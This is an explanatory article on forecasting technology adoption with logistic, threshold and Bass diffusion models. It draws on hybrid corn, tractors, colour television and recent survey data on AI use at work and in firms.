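# Forecasting AI Adoption with Diffusion and Substitution Models

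## How adoption forecasts work

Adoption forecasting uses the record of a technology's use so far to estimate how many people or firms will use it later, or how much of an existing job it will take over. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have worked on the problem since the middle of the twentieth century, studying farm seed, factory machinery and household goods, and in the 2020s forecasters have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence. They work from the adoption curve, which plots the share of a population using a technology over time. Many of these curves are S-shaped, with use rising slowly at first, then quickly once the technology has caught on, and leveling off as fewer non-users remain.

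Knowing that adoption will follow an S-shaped curve is of limited use to a forecaster, because the curve can take a few years or half a century. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, cites the clothes washer, which took more than 40 years to spread from a quarter of American households to three quarters, and the video recorder, which took less than ten.

### The logistic curve

Most forecasts describe the S with three numbers. The ceiling, K, is the share at which adoption finally levels off, and it need not be 100%. The midpoint, t0, is the date at which adoption reaches half its ceiling. The speed, b, sets how steeply the curve climbs. The usual formula that joins them is the logistic curve, where F(t) is the share using the technology at time t:

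F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential is very large and F is close to zero. At the midpoint, the exponential equals 1, so F is K/2. After that, the exponential shrinks toward zero and F approaches K.

The formula becomes much easier to work with after one rearrangement. F/K is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The odds for that fraction, adopted against not yet adopted, are F/(K − F), and putting the logistic formula in for F turns them into exp(b(t − t0)). Taking logarithms gives

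ln[F/(K − F)] = b(t − t0)

which is a straight line. Its slope is the speed, and it crosses zero at the midpoint. Take an invented tool with a ceiling of 80%, a speed of 0.5 a year and a midpoint in year 6:

| Year | Share using it (F) | F/K | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.12 | −2 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 0.27 | −1 |
| 6 | 40.0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 58.5% | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 2 |

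In a substitution model, the log-odds of a technology's market share rise in a straight line over time, even though the share itself follows an S-shaped curve. The slope of that line is the speed of substitution, and it determines the takeover time, the time the technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of its market. The log-odds rise by about 4.4 over that period, so at a speed of 0.5 per year the takeover lasts just under nine years.

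The line comes out straight only if the forecaster already knows the ceiling, K. The economist Zvi Griliches, who brought the method into economics in 1957, chose his ceilings by hand before he estimated anything else (Stokey, 2020, *Technology Diffusion*). He had long data series to look at, whereas early data give very little indication of where adoption will stop. Suppose that for the invented tool there are surveys from years 2 and 4 only. Logistic curves with ceilings of 40%, 80% and 100% can all pass exactly through both points, because speed and midpoint shift to make up the difference. By year 10 these curves reach 39%, 70% and 83%. An extra survey in year 3 would hardly help, because the curves put adoption that year at 15.1%, 14.6% and 14.5%, and a survey of 5,000 people has a standard error of about half a point.

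### What counts as adoption

Forecasters use S-shaped curves to model two different quantities. Diffusion models track how many users have adopted something new, while substitution models measure the share of a fixed job that it does in place of the old method. In the best-known substitution model, Fisher-Pry, the ratio of new to old grows exponentially, so the new method's share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Diffusion and substitution can differ widely. If every translator in an office has tried a translation program but the program drafts only one page in twenty, diffusion is complete and substitution is at 5%.

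A related distinction is between breadth, how many people or firms use a technology at all, and depth, how much of their work they use it for. According to survey figures in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, and AI assisted 6.3% of work hours. Nearly two years earlier the figures were 28.2% and 4.1%, so hours per user rose only a little and most of the growth came from new users. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who run the survey, similarly found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that weekly hours of AI use stayed flat among people who use it at work.

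Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering. They found that many years after the tools were introduced, most firms might own one while the tools produced only a small part of the industry's output. Throughout the period, use within firms lagged behind the spread across firms. This is a problem for the early literature, because Edwin Mansfield's classic studies of industrial innovations used the share of firms that had adopted a technology as a stand-in for the share of output produced with it.

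Forecasts also depend on how adoption is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a national survey of American businesses, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the start of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. A forecast of "AI adoption" could refer to any of these measures, and their ceilings will differ.

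### Why the curve bends

In the contagion explanation, adoption spreads because users influence or inform non-users. Suppose each non-user meets users at random and sometimes follows their example. New adoptions then depend on the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users. That product is small at the start, when there are few users to copy, and at the end, when few non-users are left. Young (2016) notes in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that this process, with no outside influence, produces exactly the logistic curve. The Bass model adds a constant chance that people adopt without anyone's example. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey its many descendants in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*. The basic versions of these models leave out price and quality, so a forecaster needs only past adoption data.

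In the threshold explanation, each user adopts once the gain exceeds the cost, so the adoption curve depends on prices, quality and differences between users. This holds even if everyone knows about the technology and nobody imitates anyone else. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes how he came to this view through the mechanical reaper, a costly machine that paid only on farms above a certain acreage. Farmers with smaller fields could know all about it and still have good reason not to adopt it until the relative cost of labour and machinery shifted and the machine improved. Bick and colleagues apply the same rule to AI by assuming that a worker uses it for a task when the productivity gain exceeds that worker's own cost of adopting it. Part of that cost is common to everyone who does the task, for example because the data are confidential,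 and part is personal. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) uses a model of a worker sharing time with an AI tool to show that a small improvement in capability can change usage a great deal where workers are near the threshold and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

(Sociologists also speak of "thresholds", but they mean the number of other users a person waits for before joining in. That idea belongs with contagion.)

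The contagion and break-even explanations can produce the same S-curve. David shows that adoption follows an exact logistic curve if adopters' sizes have a bell-like log-logistic distribution and the break-even size falls at a constant percentage rate. The curve's speed, b, is then the rate at which the break-even size falls multiplied by a number that is larger when adopters are more alike. It therefore measures falling costs and similarity among users, whereas under contagion it measures how readily people copy one another. David points out that b does not show how profitable the innovation is. He calls most of the rival models "observationally equivalent" in aggregate data.

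Young is somewhat more hopeful about telling the models apart. He proves that when people adopt through both contagion and outside news, growth cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted, however much people vary, whereas in some other models it can. But he also plots a contagion curve beside one that no contagion process could generate, and the two look very similar. The choice of model matters most to a forecaster when conditions change. For example, a sudden price cut has no effect in a pure contagion model but may be decisive in a threshold model.

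### Predicting one curve from another

A young technology has little data, so forecasters also use data from older ones. The simplest method is to align adoption curves by launch date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does this for AI, the internet and the personal computer, starting each at its first mass-market product (ChatGPT for AI). Measured this way, Americans are adopting AI faster than they adopted the other two. Pooled estimation is a more formal method that fits many curves together, so that estimates for technologies with little data draw on data from the rest.

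Forecasters can also borrow curves from within AI, using adoption for one type of task, such as writing software, to predict adoption for another, such as answering customers. They can do the same across modalities, the kinds of material an AI system handles (text, images, speech or video). Much of the interest in this approach comes from the possibility that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Such a technology has no single market for one curve to describe.

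"Predicting one curve from another" covers three separate claims, and a forecaster may be right about one and wrong about the others.

*Order* is the claim that AI will spread across tasks or groups in a stable sequence. Bick and colleagues have some evidence for it. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, from the US government's O\*NET database, and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. Adoption rates by task in November 2025 correlated at between 0.73 and 0.76 with the rates in three other survey waves. The waves span only nine months, however, and the ranking could still change over ten years.

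Two adoption curves have the same *speed* if they climb equally fast once they get going. Even two measures of AI adoption can give different speeds. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a logistic fit to nine years of company surveys gives a speed of 0.25, and a fit to the share of American job postings that concern AI gives 0.13. For AI agents, the paper uses a calibrated speed of 0.85, not an estimate from agents' own history. A takeover lasts almost 18 years at a speed of 0.25 and about five at 0.85. Estimated speeds also depend on the ceiling. For the invented tool, the curves through years 2 and 4 had speeds of 0.66, 0.50 and 0.48 with ceilings of 40%, 80% and 100%. In *The Diffusion of Innovations*, Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue that imposing a logistic shape can badly bias comparisons of speed, and they propose a measure based on Gini's mean difference that does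 not assume a logistic shape.

*Ceiling* is the claim that two adoption curves will level off at the same height, and it is the hardest to check early. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 87% of computer and information research scientists use generative AI at work, compared with under 8% of receptionists. These figures are consistent with receptionists starting late and eventually reaching the same level, or with their already being near the top of a much lower curve.

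There is some reason to expect the adoption curves for different tasks to be linked. Workers who had already been using generative AI six months before the survey used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, out of the 4.7 tasks that workers perform on average. This may be because keener people started earlier. To address this problem, Bick and colleagues predicted each worker's AI use from how commonly *other* people use AI for that worker's remaining tasks. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raises the chance of using it for the task in question by five to seven percentage points. The estimate still assumes that, within broad occupations, AI enthusiasts do not tend to move into the jobs whose tasks best suit AI.

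### Scoring a forecast

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. In the example of the invented tool, three curves fitted the first two surveys perfectly and then diverged by more than 40 points. The proper check is an out-of-sample test, which compares the forecast with data not used to fit the model. The forecaster picks a cut-off date, fits the curve to the data available by then, projects it forward, and measures the gap between projection and outcome, usually as an average error in percentage points or as a percentage of the true value. Repeating the test from several cut-off dates makes it less likely that a good result is due to a lucky choice of date.

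A forecast's error means little until it is compared with the error of a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". If the invented tool really had a ceiling of 80%, the curve with the 40% ceiling would miss year 10 by 31 points and the curve with the 100% ceiling would miss by 12. Extending the early trend of six points a year in a straight line would miss by 13, which is much better than the first curve and slightly worse than the second.

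American firms' own expectations about AI can also be compared with a forecast of no change. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that actual use by the end of June matched that expectation. Around the turn of 2026, 18% of firms were using AI and the expectation was 22% within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Over that period, a forecast of no change was at most two points off, while the firms' forecast was at least two points off, though the six months had not quite ended for every respondent. Part of the gap may come from the survey questions. Firms say whether they expect to use AI at some time in the next six months, while the adoption figure counts only those that used it in the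 past two weeks.

A forecaster also has to check that the series measures the same thing throughout. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. The Federal Reserve's growth figures imply an adoption rate of just under 10% under the old wording, while the rate under the new wording was about 18% at the end of the year. Anyone who fitted a curve to the combined series would have mistaken the effect of the new wording for a near-doubling of use.

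## Hybrid corn and tractors

Zvi Griliches brought the logistic curve into economics with a study of how American farmers adopted hybrid corn. Hybrid corn comes from a controlled cross between inbred parent lines, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than the older, open-pollinated corn. It began to spread in the early 1930s, but breeders had to develop different hybrids for each region's climate, insects and diseases. Each state's adoption curve is therefore close to that of a separate product launch, which makes corn a good case for testing how well one curve predicts another.

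### One curve for each state

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) used the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 states and 132 smaller crop-reporting districts. He plotted each area's shares on logistic graph paper and tried different ceilings until the points fell roughly on a straight line. He dropped the years in which the share was below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling and fitted a line to the rest. He replaced the midpoint in the previous section's formula with the year an area reached 10% of its ceiling, which he took as the date when good hybrids were on sale there in quantity.

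| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Speed (b) | Ceiling (K) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 1936 | 0.69 | 91% | 6.4 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

The fits were very close, with an R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) of 0.89 or higher in every state. Griliches warned against making too much of this, since he measured fit on the log-odds and had left out the extremes. The officials who estimated the acreage were also told to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve, so some of the S-shape may have come from their adjustments. Griliches read their correspondence and concluded that the effect was small.

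A forecaster in 1948 who knew that Georgia had just reached 10% of its ceiling could have borrowed the rest of the curve from another state. Iowa's speed and ceiling would have put Georgia at 87% four years later, while Georgia's own fitted curve gives 36%. Tennessee's curve gives 24%, and Alabama's gives 37%. Only Alabama's curve comes close, but the forecaster could not have used it in 1948 because adoption there had started at the same time as in Georgia.

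Even within a state, one district's curve was sometimes a poor guide to another's. In Alabama the districts' ceilings ran from 50% to 99%, and in Wisconsin from 60% to 98%. Iowa's nine districts, however, all had ceilings of about 100% and speeds between 1.00 and 1.25, so any of them would have predicted the others well. When some districts start later than others, their combined curve climbs more slowly than most of their individual curves. Ohio's statewide speed was 0.69, but seven of its nine districts were faster, one of them at 1.25. A speed taken from a national curve can therefore be too low for an individual place.

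### What profit explained

Griliches expected the curves to differ and wanted to explain why. He treated the start date, speed and ceiling as three separate problems.

The start date depended mostly on seed companies and public research stations. Griliches argued that companies first entered the areas where they expected the most profit, which he measured by the density of corn acreage. This was difficult to test because companies could often reuse their breeding work and sales networks in neighbouring areas, and corn density fell steadily with distance from the Corn Belt. In the raw data, he could hardly distinguish the effect of expected profit from simple outward spread. When he grouped districts by year of entry, however, density had a separate effect. Geography also supported the profit explanation. The key breeding method came from Connecticut, but commercial production took off in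 the middle of the Corn Belt, where the market was largest. In south-eastern Pennsylvania, a local peak in corn density, one district adopted hybrid corn before any of its neighbours.

Speed and ceiling depended on how much farmers gained from hybrids. If hybrids raise yields by 20% everywhere, a field that used to give 40 bushels an acre gains eight, and one that gave 20 gains only four. Griliches therefore used the old yield as a measure of the gain per acre, and average corn acreage per farm as a measure of the gain per farm. Across states, these two variables accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed (after he adjusted it for the ceiling) and 71% of the variation in ceilings. Doubling the old yield was associated with a speed about 58% higher, and doubling the corn acreage per farm with a speed about 23% higher. Across districts, the two variables explained speed about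 equally well, but they accounted for only 39% of the variation in ceilings, even with capital per farm added as a third variable.

These results rest on a weak measure of profit. Griliches had three official sources on how much hybrids outyielded older corn, but when he spot-checked them against one another he found no relationship. Partly for that reason, he used the yield of the older corn instead, which assumes that hybrids raised yields by the same percentage everywhere. Sociologists argued instead that poorer and less educated farmers adopted more slowly. An index of living standards added nothing significant to his regressions, but he admitted that "poor people" and "poor corn" were very hard to separate in the United States. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers were not especially poor.

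He also said that the numbers would not carry over to other innovations, although the method might.

### The ceilings move

Griliches's data ended in 1956, when he estimated adoption in Georgia at about 69%, below its estimated ceiling of 80%. The ceilings for the late-starting states were therefore partly forecasts. Griliches (1960) repeated the forecast in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, expecting the South to settle at roughly 70 to 80%.

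Twenty years later Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-estimated the curves with more recent data and better statistical methods. He found that ceilings had risen and that the symmetric logistic fitted poorly in many states. This also casts doubt on the speeds, because setting the ceiling too low makes the curve seem to approach it faster than it really does, as happened with the invented tool in the previous section.

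Griliches had allowed for some of this. In 1957 he noted signs that southern ceilings might have shifted, but doubted it was enough to bias his results seriously. In 1960 he wrote that a ceiling was "not unique or constant" and would change with better hybrids, a better market for corn or large changes in corn acreage. He also presented his logistic curves as a summary device, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average", and never as a law of adoption. This is a fair defence of the study as history, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know the ceiling before the curve is complete.

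Griliches (1998) later said, in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, that he had not been entirely happy with a curve driven only by time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability, so that better seed and lower prices increased it. He tested the model on Kansas data, where the upward trend was so strong that year-to-year changes in prices and yields explained almost nothing more.

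### The threshold model

A model driven by costs and gains can produce the whole curve, including its ceiling. The simplest version concerns a machine that saves labour. Let a farm have A acres, and let the machine save h hours of work per acre each year at an hourly wage of w. The machine costs c a year. The farmer gains by adopting it if whA is at least c, which means that the farm must be at least as large as the break-even size:

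A* = c/(wh)

If every farmer adopts as soon as it is profitable, the share of farms using the machine, F, is the share of farms larger than the threshold size A*. A* falls as the machine gets cheaper or wages rise. It passes the few very large farms first, then the many mid-sized ones, and finally the few small ones, so F rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives the S-shape.

David's two conditions for an exact logistic can now be written out. With log-logistic farm sizes, the share of farms larger than A is 1/(1 + (A/M)^s), where M is the median size and s is higher when farms are more alike. With a break-even size that falls at a constant rate g from a starting value A0, A* = A0 exp(−gt). Putting this into the formula for the share of farms gives

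F(t) = 1/(1 + (A0/M)^s exp(−sgt))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a speed of b = sg and a midpoint of t0 = ln(A0/M)/g.

In a hypothetical county, the median farm has 100 acres and s is 4, so about 6% of farms have more than 200 acres. The break-even size starts at 400 acres and falls by about 10% a year (g = 0.1). The speed is then 0.4, adoption reaches half the farms after 14 years, and the takeover lasts 11 years. In a second county where farm sizes vary more (s = 2), the midpoint is the same but the takeover lasts 22 years. Adoption there would look half as fast, even though every farmer adopted as soon as the break-even size fell to the size of their farm.

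In this model, the adoption ceiling can also move. If the machine stops getting cheaper when the break-even size is 80 acres, adoption stops at 71%, the share of farms above 80 acres. A logistic fitted to the data would have a fixed ceiling of 71%, but the next price cut or rise in wages would raise the actual ceiling.

This model has more trouble explaining the effect of profitability. If the machine saved twice as much labour per acre, the break-even size would halve at every date and the midpoint would come seven years earlier, but the speed would still be 0.4. Griliches and Edwin Mansfield both found that speed rose with profitability, Mansfield in a 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads.

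As Stokey describes the study, all but one of Mansfield's innovations required heavy new equipment, and the time until half the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. Mansfield measured profitability as the longest payback period that firms in an industry would accept, divided by the time the innovation actually took to pay for itself. If firms insisted on four years and a machine paid for itself in two, the score was 2. Each extra point of profitability raised the speed by 0.53, enough to cut a takeover from almost nine years to a little over four. Larger investments, measured as a share of the firm's assets, lowered the speed.

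The correlation in Mansfield's regression was 0.997, which is less impressive than it looks because he estimated six numbers from only twelve data points. The six were a constant for each of the four industries and a coefficient for each of the two variables. The coefficients were sensitive to one outlier, tin cans, although their signs held when he left it out. At the same profitability and size of investment, adoption in one industry was faster than in the other three by at least 0.23, so a speed estimated in one industry would not apply directly to another.

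Griliches thought hybrid corn spread faster where it was more profitable because farmers notice a large gain sooner than a small one. He compared this to a statistical test, which needs fewer observations when the true difference is large. Iowa farmers did test the seed. Most first planted it on a small part of their corn acreage, and almost none planted all of it the first time. The slow spread in Kansas also suggests that information mattered. By Griliches's estimate, hybrid seed there returned 300 to 1,000% on its extra cost, yet Kansas took almost ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Farmers who were sure of such returns probably would not have waited that long, although the average may hide dry western farms that gained nothing. So a model of hybrid corn adoption probably needs some learning as well as thresholds.

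### Were farmers slow to buy tractors?

The tractor was a much larger purchase than seed, and its spread took decades. American farms had over 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. Tractors spread slowly before 1940 and faster afterwards, but their inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so price alone doesn't explain the change. Economists who applied the threshold model to farm sizes concluded that many farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor there was another who should have bought one.

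Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether tractors could have spread this slowly even if farmers made no mistakes and faced no obstacles. Their model leaves out learning, imitation and limits on credit. It also has no farm-size threshold, because farmers can rent any amount of tractor power. A single representative farm chooses the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. If tractors still spread slowly in this model, the cause must be prices, wages and the quality of the machines.

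Manuelli and Seshadri first used the prices, sales and technical features of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate how much buyers paid for each feature. By this measure, the quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, a gain that was not visible in the price of a new tractor, which stayed fairly flat. They then calculated the yearly cost of using a tractor, including the value it lost when better or cheaper models were on the way. This loss gave farmers who expected tractors to improve quickly a good reason to wait.

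They next estimated that tractor and horse power were very close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5. A 10% fall in the relative cost of tractor power would raise its use relative to horse power by almost 80%. Tractors also replaced labour more easily than horses did, so a rise in wages made farming with horses relatively more expensive. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractor use also grew faster.

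Given the actual prices, wages, interest rates and running costs, the model closely tracked the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including its S-shaped growth. It did less well on horses, predicting too steep a fall in their numbers after 1940. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual figures for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices.

Manuelli and Seshadri then changed one input at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model had about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the model had far too few tractors in every decade, especially after 1940. These two runs suggest that quality mattered at least as much as wages, although Manuelli and Seshadri give wages more weight in their summary. Holding horse prices fixed made hardly any difference, because the animals were a small part of the cost of horse farming.

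This is good evidence that prices, wages and quality were enough to produce the slow spread, but much weaker evidence that nothing else slowed it. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated the elasticities from the same tractor and horse data they wanted to explain, chose other parameters to match the tractor and horse stocks in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity to match farm output throughout. They also smoothed prices and wages over five years, partly to make up for the model's lack of adjustment costs, which are a kind of friction. The close fit is not an out-of-sample forecast, because a forecaster in 1920 would have needed to know the path of farm wages through the Depression and the Second World War.

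The study shows that slow adoption of a useful technology does not prove that people are resisting it, so a forecaster cannot assume that adoption is being held back by resistance that will fade with time or persuasion. In the tractor case, inferring resistance depended on treating a 1920 tractor as the same machine as a 1950 one and on ignoring the wages of the men who drove the horses. Griliches predicted this in 1960, writing that wherever farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, a closer look would show that the change "was not as profitable as it appeared to be".

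This prediction can't be tested if any delay can be explained by an unmeasured cost. The tractor study partly avoids this problem because its data on wages, prices and the features of each tractor model come from records that don't depend on the adoption curve.

Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that the same forces operated elsewhere, though they only sketch the evidence. Nuclear power supplied less than 4% of American electricity in 1971, 11% in 1980 and around 20% by 1990, where it stayed. They attribute the rise to the oil price shocks of the 1970s, and the halt to cheaper oil and the cost of storing radioactive waste. A curve fitted to data from the 1970s could not have accounted for either cause of the halt.

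## Colour television and other household goods

Griliches fitted his curves to data on seed that farmers had been planting for years. A company about to build a factory for a new appliance needs a forecast much earlier, mostly to learn when sales will peak and how high. Most households buy a television or clothes dryer once and keep it for years, so yearly sales rise while the product is catching on and fall when few non-owners remain, even though ownership is still growing.

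The marketing researcher Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed the model that forecasters still use for this problem. (The journal printed the words of the title in the wrong order.)

### From a hazard to a curve

The Bass model starts from a hazard, which is the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product will buy it in the coming short interval, expressed as a yearly rate. Let F be the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought, and f the rate at which F is growing. Bass assumed that the hazard rises in a straight line with F:

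f/(1 − F) = p + qF

The coefficient p is the hazard for a person who has no owners to copy, and q measures how much each increase in ownership adds to it. Multiplying both sides by 1 − F gives the growth of ownership at any moment:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

To find F at a given date, collect everything that involves F on one side and split the fraction in two:

[q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF = (p + q) dt

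Each part integrates to a logarithm. Since nobody owns the product at launch, F is 0 when t is 0, and the result is

ln[(p + qF)/(p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

This is a straight line in time, much like the log-odds line of the logistic curve. Solving it for F gives the closed form:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

If q is zero, nobody copies anyone and the S-shape disappears, because sales are highest on the first day and fall from then on. If p is very small, the curve is almost exactly a logistic with speed q. In between, the curve is a logistic with speed p + q, stretched slightly so that it starts at zero on the launch date.

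Sales peak when (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest. As a function of F this is a parabola that equals zero at F = −p/q and F = 1, so its top lies halfway between them, at F = 1/2 − p/(2q). Putting that value into the straight line gives the date of the peak:

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

The third number in the model is m, the number of people who will eventually buy. Total buyers by time t are mF(t), and yearly sales are mf(t). Doubling m doubles every sales figure and leaves the date of the peak unchanged.

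With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, close to the averages researchers have found across many products, new adoptions peak after ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6.2 years.

| Years after launch | Share of eventual buyers who own it | Sales per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 300,000 |
| 2 | 9% | 570,000 |
| 4 | 23% | 910,000 |
| 6 | 44% | 1,100,000 |
| 8 | 65% | 970,000 |
| 10 | 81% | 630,000 |

When sales peak, 46% of eventual buyers own the product. In this example, about a fifth of all buyers act independently. If the contagion explanation is right, the rest buy because of the owners around them.

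### The colour television forecast

Bass applied the model to past sales of eleven household durables and found that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. Because those peaks had already happened, the result shows that the curve has the right shape, but not that anyone could have drawn it in advance. Bernhardt and Mackenzie wrote in 1972 that they were "skeptical" about the model's immediate practical value, according to a history of diffusion research by Muller and Peres.

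He also made a real forecast, for colour television sets in the United States, which placed the sales peak in 1968. In November 1966, *The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966) put that year's output at 4.5 to 4.7 million sets, about 80% more than in 1965, and projected 6.5 to 7.0 million for 1967. Ward thought volume could rise further once smaller and cheaper sets arrived. According to Time's *Color TV*, manufacturers were counting on more than seven million in 1967 but soon cut their estimates by a million. Zenith's president blamed "consumer uncertainty", while others blamed tight money and the threat of a tax rise. At that point, his forecast of an early peak looked better than the industry's optimistic projections.

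Over the next few years the picture was less flattering. LaPadula (1973), in *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics*, a study from Bell Laboratories, lists the share of American households with a colour set:

| Year | Households with colour television | Gain on previous year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| 1966 | 9.0% | 4.1 |
| 1967 | 15.6% | 6.6 |
| 1968 | 22.8% | 7.2 |
| 1969 | 30.4% | 7.6 |
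| 1970 | 37.4% | 7.0 |
| 1971 | 45.3% | 7.9 |

If first purchases of colour sets had peaked in 1968, the gains in ownership should have shrunk afterwards. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, they would have been about 30% below the peak three years later. Instead, households kept buying their first colour sets at a steady rate, and the last gain was the largest. The market was clearly bigger than a 1968 peak implied.

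The start of the series is just as hard for the model to fit. Ownership grew by about 30% a year between 1959 and 1962. Growth then sped up to 58%, 67% and 72% a year, and reached 83% between 1965 and 1966. A Bass curve cannot reproduce this acceleration, because its percentage growth rate, (p/F + q)(1 − F), falls as F rises. No choice of p, q and m will fit the whole record from the first colour broadcasts. A forecaster has to leave out the early years and then decide when the "launch" took place.

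LaPadula explained the pause and the revival without imitation. In his model, a household's adoption hazard is a constant multiplied by the share of network programmes broadcast in colour and by the probability that a household with that income would pay the price of the cheapest set. That probability is zero if the set costs more than the household has available. Ownership picked up at about the time prices fell, in 1963 and 1964. Versions of the model that included the influence of other owners fitted only slightly better, and LaPadula judged that the improvement did not justify the extra parameters. His three-parameter model stayed within 30% of the data while ownership grew from about 0.01% of households to 45%.

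He then tested the model by estimating its parameters from data up to 1965 and projecting ownership to 1971. Actual ownership fell within his forecast limits. But he used the actual prices, incomes and programme schedules for 1965 to 1971, which nobody had in 1965, and his limits allowed the constant to be 50% higher or lower. The result supports his explanation of the curve more than it shows that he could have forecast it.

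Manufacturers had similar trouble forecasting sales over a longer period. Bayus, Hong and Labe, who later described how RCA forecast its colour television sales, reported that no single model worked for the whole period. The review *Forecasting* (2020) discusses a model by Guseo and Guidolin that tries to deal with slow starts by letting the market potential, m, grow as people learn about the product. It forecasts considerably better than the basic Bass model, mainly because it better describes the early part of the series, where growth often slows for a while.

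### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Colour television went wrong for the forecaster mainly at the ceiling, and the algebra shows why. Let N be the number of people who have bought so far. Multiplying Bass's equation by m turns it into an equation for yearly sales:

sales = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

A forecaster can estimate the three coefficients from past sales and use them to calculate p, q and m. The last term bends the curve down, but it is tiny at first. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, it lowers yearly sales by 2% when 5% of eventual buyers own the product, and by 15% when 20% do. Ordinary fluctuations in sales can easily hide a 2% effect.

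The logistic curve has the same difficulty, as the invented tool in the first section showed. Suppose, as a second example, that surveys find 4% of firms use some tool in year 0 and 10% use it in year 2. Two logistic curves fit both figures exactly, one with a ceiling of 100% and a speed of 0.49, and the other with a ceiling of 30% and a speed of 0.59.

| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 30% |
|---|---|---|
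| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 18.6% |
| 6 | 44.1% | 25.2% |
| 8 | 67.8% | 28.4% |

By year 4 an ordinary survey could tell the two curves apart, but the lower curve has passed its midpoint by then and most of its growth is over. So the evidence that would warn a company against building a second factory arrives after the company has to decide. (Surveys of AI use have the same problem, which a later section takes up.)

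The colour television figures show that this can go badly with real data. If percentage growth is slowing, exactly one logistic curve passes through any three consecutive years of ownership, and its ceiling can be calculated directly.

| Years used | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
|---|---|
| 1964–1966 | none, because growth was still speeding up |
| 1965–1967 | 63% |
| 1966–1968 | 35% |
| 1967–1969 | 50% |
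| 1968–1970 | 53% |
| 1969–1971 | 133% |

The 35% ceiling estimated from the 1966 to 1968 data was already too low by 1970, when 37% of households had a colour set. The last ceiling is impossible. A curve through three points is less stable than one fitted to the whole series, but a company forecasting in 1966 had only two or three useful years of data.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can estimate the market size m with any accuracy from fewer than about m^(2/3) purchases. For a market of one million, that is 10,000 purchases. The limit holds even if the forecaster knows how strongly people imitate one another, sees every purchase, and faces no randomness except in the timing of each purchase. These assumptions make the task easier than it really is.

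If people buy a product almost entirely because others have, sales grow exponentially from the first buyer. Going from one buyer to 10,000, only 1% of a market of a million, then takes two thirds as long as going from one to a million. Baek and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the eventual number of buyers for such products until at least two thirds of the way to the sales peak. In their tests, products sold by Amazon behaved as the theory predicts. The rate of imitation, however, is easy to learn from early data.

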